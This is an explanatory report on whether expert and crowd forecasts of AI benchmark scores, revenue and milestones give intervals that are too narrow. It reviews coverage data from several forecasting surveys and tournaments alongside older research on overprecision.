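# Thin tails in expert forecasts of AI capability, and whether structured expert judgment corrects them

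## What does it mean for a forecast's tails to be too thin?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often give a number with a range around it. Suppose a researcher asks an expert what the best score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems, will be at the end of next year. A careful expert might answer that the best system will solve about 40% of the tasks, with an 80% chance that the figure lands between 30% and 55%. Anyone planning around this forecast needs the range at least as much as the 40%, because the range shows which outcomes to prepare for. The tails of the forecast are the parts that cover outcomes far from its centre. A forecaster whose tails are too thin gives those outcomes less probability than the available knowledge supports, and is surprised more often than the stated odds imply.

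One source of such forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three rounds, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. About 1,400 members of the public also take part, along with 60 superforecasters, who were highly accurate in earlier, mostly geopolitical, forecasting tournaments. The questions range from electricity use to scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days.

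Structured expert judgment is a much older practice, with formal procedures for eliciting, testing and combining experts' probabilities. It grew out of risk studies of nuclear plants and other engineered systems, where serious accidents were too rare for analysts to estimate their probabilities from past records. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) lists sea-level rise, volcanic hazard and food-borne disease among its typical uses today. Its best-known version, Roger Cooke's classical model, tests experts on questions whose answers the analyst already knows and gives more weight to the experts who do well.

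### Quantiles, intervals and coverage

A complete probability forecast of a benchmark score is a curve that assigns a probability to every score from 0% to 100%. Few people can draw one from scratch, so surveys usually ask for quantiles, which are points on the curve. The forecaster's 10th percentile is the score they think the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below. The 50th percentile is the median, which they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below.

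A credible interval is the range between two quantiles. The forecaster in the example has a 10th percentile of 30% and a 90th percentile of 55%, so the range from 30% to 55% is an 80% interval. It is a central interval because the forecaster puts 10% probability below it and 10% above it.

Those three numbers don't determine how likely extreme scores are. The forecaster gave a 10% chance of a score above 55% but didn't specify how that chance is spread over the higher scores. A normal curve fitted to the median and the 90th percentile implies about a 1 in 300 chance of a score of 72% or more, while a heavier-tailed curve through the same two points (a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom) implies about 1 in 50. "Thin tails" can therefore mean that the ends of the interval are too close together or that the probability beyond them falls too fast, and the interval only gives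 information about the first.

For most of LEAP's numerical questions, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th and 75th bound a 50% interval, which leaves half of the probability outside it. To pool the forecasts, Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each panelist's answers, and they acknowledge that this requires an assumption about the curve's shape, especially in the tails. The far tails of the pooled distributions therefore depend partly on the analysts' assumption.

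Coverage is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the true value. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals have about 80% coverage over many questions. In *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts using decompositions of the interval score*, Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) ask for somewhat more. They want about 10% of outcomes to fall below a central 80% interval and 10% above it, because a forecaster could reach 80% coverage with every miss on the same side. They also warn that errors can cancel in the average. If an expert's 80% intervals caught every result on old benchmarks and 60% of results on new ones, and the two kinds were equally common, overall coverage would be 80%, but the intervals would miss results on new benchmarks twice as often as they should.

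### Too narrow, or in the wrong place

Suppose the outcome in the running example is 72%, 17 points above the top of the interval. There are at least two ways to describe what went wrong.

The first is overprecision. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) defines it as a belief distribution narrower than reality warrants, and distinguishes it from overrating one's performance and from overrating oneself relative to others. On this reading, 40% was a sensible centre, but the information available at the time supported a wider range, roughly 15% to 75%.

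The other is location error, where the forecast's interval was reasonably wide but too high or too low. Perhaps the evidence supported a median of 65%, in which case an interval of the same 25-point width, from 55% to 80%, would have contained the outcome comfortably.

It's also possible that the forecast was sound, since one outcome in ten should land above the upper end of a calibrated forecaster's range. A miss of 17 points is hard to attribute to chance if the forecaster assumed something like a normal curve, and easier if they assumed a heavier tail, but they never stated which.

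One miss can't show which explanation is right, because they all fit the same three numbers and the same 72% result. But they call for different corrections. An overprecise forecaster should widen the forecast, while one with a location error should find out why the centre was too low, perhaps by looking again at the trend. Widening the forecast would have included the 72% in that case too, but it would have left the median too low and put much of the extra width on low scores that were unlikely given the evidence.

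The line between the two errors isn't perfectly sharp. Someone who knows that their central estimate could easily be off by 20 points ought to put that doubt into the width, so a badly centred forecast with a narrow interval usually involves some overprecision as well. The distinction becomes useful over many questions, where the side on which the misses fall carries information. Here is roughly what three invented forecasters would see over 20 unrelated questions with 80% intervals:

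| Forecaster | Outcomes below | Outcomes inside | Outcomes above | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 2 | 16 | 2 | 80% |
| Well centred, intervals about half the right width | 5 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Right width, centred too low by half an interval | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The last two have the same coverage but opposite problems. Forecasters with full distributions can do the same check in more detail by recording the percentile of their own forecast at which each outcome landed and plotting these percentiles as a histogram. Thordis Thorarinsdottir's section of *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, explains how to read the histogram. Calibrated forecasts produce a flat histogram. A U shape, with outcomes piling up at both extremes, means too little spread, a hump in the middle means too much, and a lopsided histogram means bias.

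Real forecasts can be too narrow with little location error, or they can have both errors. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) compared 26 influenza models and found two with fairly accurate centres but distributions that were too sharp, with tails that were too light. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* shows both errors together. Participants in its experiment gave ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, but the average hit rate was between about 30% and 35%. In most of the misses, the whole range was too high, on a scale with a lower limit but no upper limit. The participants were surely overprecise, but their hit rate doesn't measure width alone.

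People can also make their intervals too wide. In *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, Moore and Schatz (2020) had participants guess strangers' weights from photographs and predict draws from a bingo cage, each time giving a 25th and a 75th percentile. Those 50% intervals contained 69% of the weights and 66% of the draws, so they were too wide. Moore and Schatz mention earlier work in which people set their 50% intervals about as wide as their 98% intervals. If AI experts do something similar, a survey that asks only for 50% intervals could find ones that look wide enough, even though the same experts' 98% intervals would be far too narrow.

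### Many misses with one cause

A single miss is weak evidence that a forecast's tails are too thin. More misses strengthen the evidence, but they add less when the outcomes share a cause than when they are independent.

If a calibrated forecaster gives 80% intervals for ten unrelated benchmarks, the chance that all ten results land above the upper end is about one in ten billion. But if one new training method lifts all ten scores together, the ten misses are close to being one event, and the chance could be nearly one in ten. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with end-of-2025 scores and finds a close match on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and a 20-point underestimate on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Because these scores come from one year of largely the same models, they shouldn't each count as a separate test, whether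 the forecasts were accurate or not.

Calleo estimates how much correlation between questions distorts the classical model's calibration test, which treats them as independent. When a factor that affects many questions turns out differently from what everyone expected, a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score "without being wrong about anything except one shared anomaly". In Calleo's simulations, the standard test rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts at a threshold that should have rejected 5%. In three social-science studies, sets of 18 to 21 test questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the verdict on any individual expert depended on how Calleo modelled the dependence. Under the same model, if every pair of questions has a leftover correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions carries more information than about 15 independent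 ones.

None of these figures come from AI forecasting, where the correlation between benchmarks is plausibly higher because a few new models set most of the top scores in a given year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, finds that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration and that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The track record on any one benchmark is therefore short.

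### Why not always answer "0 to 100%"?

Intervals can also be too wide. If a forecaster answers "0 to 100%" for every benchmark score, every score will fall inside the interval, but 80% intervals should contain the score only about 80% of the time, and the reader learns nothing from them. Even correct coverage doesn't guarantee that intervals are informative. A forecaster could get exactly 80% coverage by answering "0 to 100%" on eight questions out of ten and giving intervals on the other two that are so narrow they miss.

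These answers lack sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a forecast can be calibrated but uninformative, and that a sharp forecast isn't trustworthy unless it is also calibrated. The usual goal, from Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery's *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007), is the sharpest forecast that remains calibrated. They showed by simulation why calibration alone is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a current state at random, and then an outcome scattered around that state. One forecaster knew the state and gave exactly the right distribution. Another ignored the state and always gave the long-run spread of outcomes, which made its 80% intervals about 1.4 times as wide. Both had flat histograms. A third forecaster erred at random in each round by aiming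 too high, aiming too low or spreading too wide, and its histogram also looked flat.

The interval score puts width and misses into one number, and lower is better. For an interval from $l$ to $u$,

$$\text{score} = (u - l) + \frac{2}{a} \times d,$$

where $a$ is the probability that the forecaster left outside the interval and $d$ is the distance by which the outcome fell outside it (zero if it fell inside). For an 80% interval $a$ is 0.2, so every point of distance costs 10 points of score. With the outcome at 72%, the original interval of 30% to 55% scores 25 + 10 × 17 = 195. A wider interval of 20% to 75% scores its width, 55. The table adds the relocated interval, the empty answer and a more ordinary outcome of 45%:

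| Interval | Score if the outcome is 45% | Score if the outcome is 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 55% (narrow) | 25 | 195 |
| 20% to 75% (wide) | 55 | 55 |
| 55% to 80% (narrow, moved up) | 125 | 25 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 100 |

The wide interval scores 30 points worse than the original on an ordinary question and 140 points better on a question like this one. If these were the only two kinds of outcome, the wide interval would have the better average once misses made up more than about 18% of them. An interval of "0 to 100%" scores better than the original at 72%, but worse than the wide one in both columns.

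The factor of $2/a$ is chosen so that forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs. Raising the upper end of an 80% interval by one point always adds one point to the score for the extra width, and it reduces the expected penalty by 10 points multiplied by the chance that the outcome lies above the new upper end. The expected score therefore falls as long as that chance is above 10%. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected score should set the upper end at their own 90th percentile and, by the same reasoning, the lower end at their 10th.

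The interval score, however, penalises thin tails fairly lightly. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. On a weighted average of interval scores at many levels, the second forecast does better (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because its quantiles lie closer to the outcome. The first does better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, because its tail is a little heavier. Someone who mainly worries about being surprised by an extreme result therefore has reason to prefer the logarithmic score. But that score requires a full distribution, and with only three quantiles from each expert, an analyst would have to assume the shape of the tails.

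## How well have AI forecasters' intervals held up?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks. People still discuss two of them, MATH (problems from mathematics contests) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level). Between 60 and 70 people on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, gave probability distributions for June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

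Two of the first four results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. Forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% on MATH in June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the actual score was 67.5%. The results on the other two benchmarks, one on video recognition and one on images altered to fool a classifier, fell inside the intervals. Four calibrated and independent intervals would produce two or more misses about 5% of the time, but these misses were hardly independent, since better language models caused both.

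Hypermind's software was part of the problem, because it capped the spread of the distributions people could enter and so made some intervals narrower than the forecasters wanted. But the cap doesn't explain why the centre of the forecast was nearly 38 points too low. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong track record, to predict the 2026 MATH score using software that allowed any shape of distribution. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Hypermind's median for June 2025 was 52%, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time. The best score by the start of 2025 was 94.8%, according to the resolution of Barnett's (2021) question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*.

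### Benchmarks came in high, other measures low

MATH and MMLU both test language models, so forecasts of them can't show whether forecasters underestimate AI progress in general. A Metaculus tournament that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 had a much broader scope, with questions on benchmark scores, computing hardware, the number of new papers in various subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Those 69 had horizons of six months to more than six years, and each had between 25 and 100 forecasters.

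For each question, Prieto took the site's pooled forecast at closing time and recorded the percentile at which the outcome landed. Over all 69 questions, the percentiles were consistent with the flat histogram of a calibrated forecaster. When Prieto split the questions by type, however, benchmark results tended to land high in the forecast distributions, and results on computing and publications tended to land low. Economic results also landed slightly low, but by too little to rule out chance. The overall histogram was therefore flat at least partly because the location errors on benchmarks offset those on computing and publications.

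Prieto doubts that all the non-benchmark questions measured AI progress well. Some hardware questions were about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

Prieto found that when a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, only a fifth of the outcomes below the median should fall that low, but here more than half did. Assuming normal distributions, this pattern could come from well-centred intervals about half the right width, or from intervals of the right width centred about 1.1 standard deviations too high. Given the overestimates on computing and publications, both errors probably contributed.

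The crowd's overall accuracy was modest. About 70% of its forecasts scored better than a flat distribution over the allowed range, but its average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Prieto found no sign that scores worsened as the time between closing and resolution grew. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts did better in an earlier, smaller series, averaging 1.77 on its 11 resolved numerical questions. Prieto found no bias in either direction, and results on the yes/no questions faintly suggested that the forecasters had been too cautious.

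### Experts had better centres than superforecasters

The second year of Steinhardt's contest went better for some of the forecasters. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several groups' forecasts with the June 2023 results, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the forecasts Steinhardt himself had registered in July 2022. He judged the Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same date to be slightly better than his. The crowd's 50% interval for MATH runs from 70.7% to 79.5% in Metaculus' later record of the question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*. The result fell just below that interval, which is unremarkable because a well-calibrated 50% interval misses about half the time.

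Hypermind's forecasters missed again on MMLU, where the result was far outside their distribution. Their median was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had pointed out publicly that combining two techniques from published models would already give about 74.2%. Sarma and colleagues cite Steinhardt's experiment as evidence that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress, though that description fits the first year better than the second.

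The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger comparison of the two groups, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. In it, 169 domain experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The last row refers to gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

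| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The first three rows presumably give the chance of a score at least as high as the one reached, because the probability of any exact score would be near zero. If so, the results fell at about the experts' 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles, well inside an 80% interval. They fell at about the superforecasters' 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles, so two of the three were just outside an 80% interval and all were inside a 90% one. All four outcomes were on the high side of both groups' forecasts. This looks like a location error, mild for the experts and larger for the superforecasters, although the outcomes weren't independent.

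The experts' tails may still have been too thin. Steinhardt found that the experts' intervals for 2024 were narrower than the superforecasters', measured from the median to the 95th percentile. The 2024 results weren't in yet, so he compared both groups' forecasts with Metaculus's newer ones instead. These implied a 15% chance that MATH scores would pass the experts' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that MMLU scores would, when both chances should have been near 5%. The chances of passing the superforecasters' 95th percentile were 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU.

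Steinhardt's own MATH forecast for 2024 is a good test of interval width because his median was almost the same as the experts' (80.7% against 80%). His 95th percentile was 97.5%, and theirs was 95%. With the same stand-in, the chance of a result above his 95th percentile was 7%. Those 2.5 points in the upper tail accounted for most of the difference between a reasonable forecast and an overprecise one. Steinhardt attributed this to practice at calibration.

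If the record on MATH was 94.8% at the end of 2024, as Barnett's question records, it was just below the experts' 95th percentile. That is hard to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 21.4%, which implies that the experts put more than a fifth of their probability above the result. The tournament may have used a result from earlier in 2024, when the record was lower. The pooling method could also matter, since averaging many people's probabilities usually leaves more probability in the tail than taking the median of their 95th percentiles.

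The superforecasters' first answers in the tournament had been much worse, with a 95th percentile of only 55% for MATH in 2024. Google's Minerva model had raised the record from 7% to 50% around the time these answers were due, and many of the forecasters evidently hadn't taken it into account. They had raised their forecasts substantially by the final stage.

The same people were too optimistic about another technology, hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The superforecasters' median forecast for its 2024 price was \$4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was \$3.50, but the actual price was \$7.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual members of either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes the rule's success to the choice of questions, many of which concerned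 slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen.

The XPT's organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust. They divided participants into four groups by near-term accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of existential risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. The groups differed little in accuracy, so this is weak evidence in either direction, but it doesn't support the idea that forecasters who were right about MATH will also be right about risk by 2100.

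### One-year intervals that mostly held

The strongest evidence against the claim that AI forecasts generally have thin tails comes from a survey that the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran for 2025. The site recruited the 421 participants mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The participants were knowledgeable enthusiasts with unusually high expectations of AI, although they included some forecasters with strong records.

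Participants forecast results about a year ahead and could add an 80% interval to each numerical answer. The table shows the share of those intervals that contained the actual result, and the median forecast of everyone who answered. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research tasks, SWE-bench Verified tests software repairs, and OSWorld tests ordinary computer use. A RE-Bench score of 1 matches a human expert's reference solution.

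| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Valid intervals | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 132 | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$16bn | \$30.4bn | 111 | 57.7% |
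| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 111 | 73.0% |

Average coverage on the five benchmarks was 81%, almost exactly the stated level. This is evidence against the view that AI forecasters always give intervals that are too narrow.

The coverage figure is less reliable than 684 intervals would suggest, because everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome. The five benchmark rows therefore amount to at most five observations, and those weren't independent either. Forecasters can also get high coverage with thin tails if their intervals happen to be centred on the outcome, since even a very narrow interval would then contain it. On RE-Bench, the median forecast was nearly perfect.

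Cybench is a harder test for that reason. The median forecast was 20 points too low, but 70% of the intervals were still wide enough to contain the result. Epoch AI suggests that the median was low because some participants hadn't extrapolated the existing trend and others thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test.

The reverse happened on FrontierMath, where the median forecast was within a point of the outcome but nearly a quarter of the intervals missed it. Participants had different information because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result and the median after it was around 10% above, so the overall median was close because it combined two groups that were wrong in opposite directions.

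The 85.8% coverage figure for OSWorld may be out of date. Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, but the appendix that reports coverage still uses the older number. If the 85.8% was computed from 66.3%, the true coverage is probably lower, because the new outcome is further from the median. For instance, intervals that ended at 70% would have changed from hits to misses. The benchmark itself has also changed, since its maintainers altered most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages.

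Between 35% and 39% of those who answered each question gave a valid interval. These people may be more used to thinking in probabilities than those who skipped it, in which case the coverage overstates how well the whole group would have done. Some participants clearly didn't look into the questions closely, since a few forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the tasks' theoretical maximums. Careless intervals can be too wide as easily as too narrow, and wide ones raise coverage without showing skill.

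Coverage was worst on revenue. The AI Digest had supplied a starting figure of \$4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the correct figure for the end of that year was about \$6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would still have given only \$19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains a small part of the miss, and growth of about 4.8 times in a year explains the rest. The central forecasts were too low, and two in five intervals were too narrow to include the actual figure. On public concern, most participants instead overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem.

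### Ninety percent intervals that can't all be right

Late in 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI, each for both 2027 and 2030. Carlini (2025) published the answers before any could be scored. One question was what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Readers' intervals for 2027 differed so much that at most half of them can contain the correct answer, whatever it turns out to be.

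This works without an outcome because of a simple bound. Let $c(x)$ be the share of intervals that contain a possible outcome $x$. Whatever probabilities one assigns to the outcomes, the expected share of correct intervals can't exceed the largest value of $c(x)$:

$$E[c(X)] \le \max_x c(x) \le 0.5.$$

If every reader's 90% interval had been calibrated, the expected share of intervals containing the true value would have been 0.9. The actual share was lower, so the group as a whole was overprecise on this question, even if some members weren't.

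Besides giving narrow intervals, the readers must have disagreed about where the answer lay by more than those intervals allowed, because intervals with the same centre overlap however narrow they are. Each reader could have guessed that other informed people would disagree, but few widened their intervals enough to include those views.

Some readers' ranges were centred too low from the start. A few ended below the 50th percentile of contestants, a level Carlini thought OpenAI's o1 model had probably reached when he posted the questions. By the time he published the answers, o3 was in the top 1% on the contest site Codeforces. These readers were out of date on what AI could already do, which is a different error from overestimating how well they could predict what it would do in three years.

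Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout the survey. For example, some readers gave 90% odds that the most valuable AI company would be worth between \$300 billion and \$500 billion. But he thought the answers on whether the transformer, the standard design for language models, would remain dominant looked fairly well calibrated. Most of this is Carlini's impression of the distributions, and only the programming question has a firm bound.

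Carlini's readers and the AI Digest's participants were all volunteers interested in AI, yet their intervals look very different. Carlini asked people to forecast two to five years ahead instead of one, and he asked for an interval on every question, including from people who might have skipped it in the other survey. He also asked for 90% intervals instead of 80%, and people may not widen their intervals much when asked for a higher probability. The two surveys aren't enough to tell which of these differences mattered.

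### Forecasts that ran ahead of events, and then behind

In 2025, the forecasters who expected the most progress were often too high, so the results on MATH and the olympiad don't mean that forecasters should simply expect more. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the AI Digest survey, reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She underestimated revenue, forecasting about \$17 billion.

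*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimate that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace it described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was especially slow. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about \$20 billion, slightly exceeded the scenario's \$18 billion. The overall figure depends on how one averages. Weighting each prediction equally, rather than each category, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

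A scenario is a single path with no interval around it, so this grading can only reveal a location error (a forecast that was too fast or too slow), and perhaps not even that. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the scenario was meant as something like an 80th-percentile case for speed, and that most of the team had later median dates. Progress at two-thirds or three-quarters of the scenario's pace is therefore roughly what the team should have expected.

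The direction changed in 2026. That January, Cotra gave medians and 60% intervals (20th to 80th percentile) for several year-end quantities. One was the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, in hours of expert work, that a model completes half the time. The best published figure was then about five hours, and Cotra's median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a range from 15 to roughly 40. By March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra already considered the software forecasts much too conservative. *My reactions to I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that within six weeks of the forecast a new model had been measured at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66. That margin for one existing model was wider than Cotra's interval for the whole year's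 progress. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also moved toward faster progress. In it, Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, brought forward his median date for an AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Cotra's revenue forecast for December 2026 had a wider interval, from \$60 billion to \$300 billion, with a median of \$110 billion. The 2025 outcome was about 1.8 times Cotra's forecast. The same proportional miss in 2026 would give about \$200 billion, well inside the range.

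Cotra also gave AI systems about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. If those probabilities were calibrated, AI systems should manage about four of the first five and one of the second five. Planned Obsolescence (2026) published Cotra's interim scores in August. Among the likelier tasks, AI systems had clearly finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of that year's mathematical olympiad. Cotra thought a simple visual novel was probably within reach and a coherent four-minute video was close, but couldn't tell whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party. Among the harder tasks, AI systems had met the one on research-level mathematics at least in spirit, though people disputed whether they could write up a paper well enough for a top journal. Planning a wedding for 100 guests was still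 far off.

The stated probabilities were holding up, even though Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. This is possible because yes/no forecasts with a year-end deadline don't measure how early a task is completed. A task expected in November counts as the same success if an AI completes it in August. Ten tasks in five fields are also too few to distinguish good calibration from fair calibration.

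### Where the errors were of width and where of location

Forecasters' central estimates have missed in both directions. Forecasters were too low on benchmarks in 2022. The boldest forecasters were too high on several benchmarks in 2025, then too low on software in early 2026. On economic measures, the Metaculus crowd was slightly too high before 2023, while AI Digest's participants were too low on revenue by almost half. Adding a fixed amount to every forecast would have helped in some years and hurt in others. When no one can say in advance which way the central estimate will be wrong, the uncertainty should be expressed through wider intervals.

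The clearest evidence of intervals with the wrong width comes from Carlini's survey, where no outcome could make the answers calibrated. The evidence is weaker for the XPT's experts, because it relies on a proxy for the results and covers only the upper tails of their forecasts. It is weaker still for the Metaculus tournament. Hypermind's forecasters gave intervals on MATH that were too narrow given what they knew, since the benchmark was new and few people had tried to improve on it. But their central estimate was so low that only a very wide interval would have included the result. Among the groups whose intervals were scored, the AI Digest's volunteers came closest to their stated coverage, but only on benchmarks.

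The forecast horizon may partly explain which intervals held up. Those that did were for one year, and the ones that look worst were for two years or more. But Hypermind's worst miss was on a forecast of less than a year, and Prieto found no effect of horizon within the Metaculus tournament. Across the other studies, the people, the questions and the intervals' stated probability changed along with the horizon, so its effect can't be separated from theirs.

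The comparison between groups is also incomplete. In the XPT, the superforecasters' central estimates were further off, but the experts' intervals were apparently narrower, so neither group did better on both measures. Nobody has yet scored a large set of 80% or 90% intervals from established AI researchers over many resolved questions. Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate calibration records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These would supply most of the missing evidence if every group gave intervals at the same confidence levels on the same questions.

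## Why do experts in any field give intervals that are too narrow?

Overprecision is a much older finding than AI forecasting. In the 1960s Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa of Harvard asked students to give probability intervals for quantities they didn't know. Their account, *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982), is still the usual starting point. Yaniv and Foster recount in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997) that the students' 98% intervals missed the true value 42% of the time, when they should have missed it 2% of the time. Twice as many true values fell outside the students' 50% intervals as inside, according to a passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025).

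If the errors followed a normal curve, those figures would mean that the 50% intervals were about 64% as wide as they should have been, and the 98% intervals, which reach further into the tails, only about 35% as wide.

Some overprecision could come from inconsistent interval widths. Suppose a person's 90% intervals have the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. On a normal curve, the narrow ones cover 59% of outcomes and the wide ones 99%, for an average of 79%. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested for this effect with questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. They concluded that it could contribute, but that the main cause was intervals that were systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as the person's knowledge warranted. On a normal curve, an 80% interval cut to 40% of its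 proper width covers about 39% of outcomes.

### Finance executives and the stock market

Quiz questions have little to do with most people's work. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey studied forecasts closer to those that professionals make. In 40 quarterly surveys from June 2001 to March 2011, they asked senior finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, what return they expected on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. The executives also gave a low and a high figure, and thought the actual return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below the low one and a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding the high one.

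The actual return fell inside 36% of these 80% intervals. The 13,346 forecasts concern only 40 outcomes, and one-year returns measured every quarter overlap. Ben-David and colleagues allow for the overlap and estimate a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which still leaves coverage far below 80%.

Returns fell below the intervals 30.5% of the time and above them 33.2%, so over the decade the executives were not strongly biased toward optimism or pessimism. Over shorter periods the misses were lopsided. In the calm market from mid-2003 to late 2006, coverage rose to 59%, and nearly all the misses were returns above the interval. But the executives' central forecasts had no detectable power to predict returns, so their intervals needed to be wide enough to cover both good and bad years.

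Their intervals averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of one-year returns since 1950 spanned 42.2 points. If returns were normally distributed with that spread, a well-centred 14.5-point interval would cover about 34% of outcomes, so the narrowness alone is roughly enough to explain the result.

Ben-David and colleagues also checked whether the executives' intervals were too narrow because they were bad with numbers. They asked how many years a dollar would take to reach a million if it doubled every year. Just over half answered within a year of the correct figure, 20, and the size of a person's error was not significantly related to the width of their intervals. A follow-up, *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), found that executives widened their intervals after a miss. Across 14,800 forecasts, however, the intervals remained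 far too narrow, although the central forecasts were unbiased.

### Starting from a best guess

The oldest explanation is anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman applied to this problem in 1974. Someone asked for a 90% interval starts with a single best guess. They move up from it until the numbers start to seem implausible, then move down in the same way. If people tend to stop at the first value that seems doubtful, both ends of the interval will be too close to the guess.

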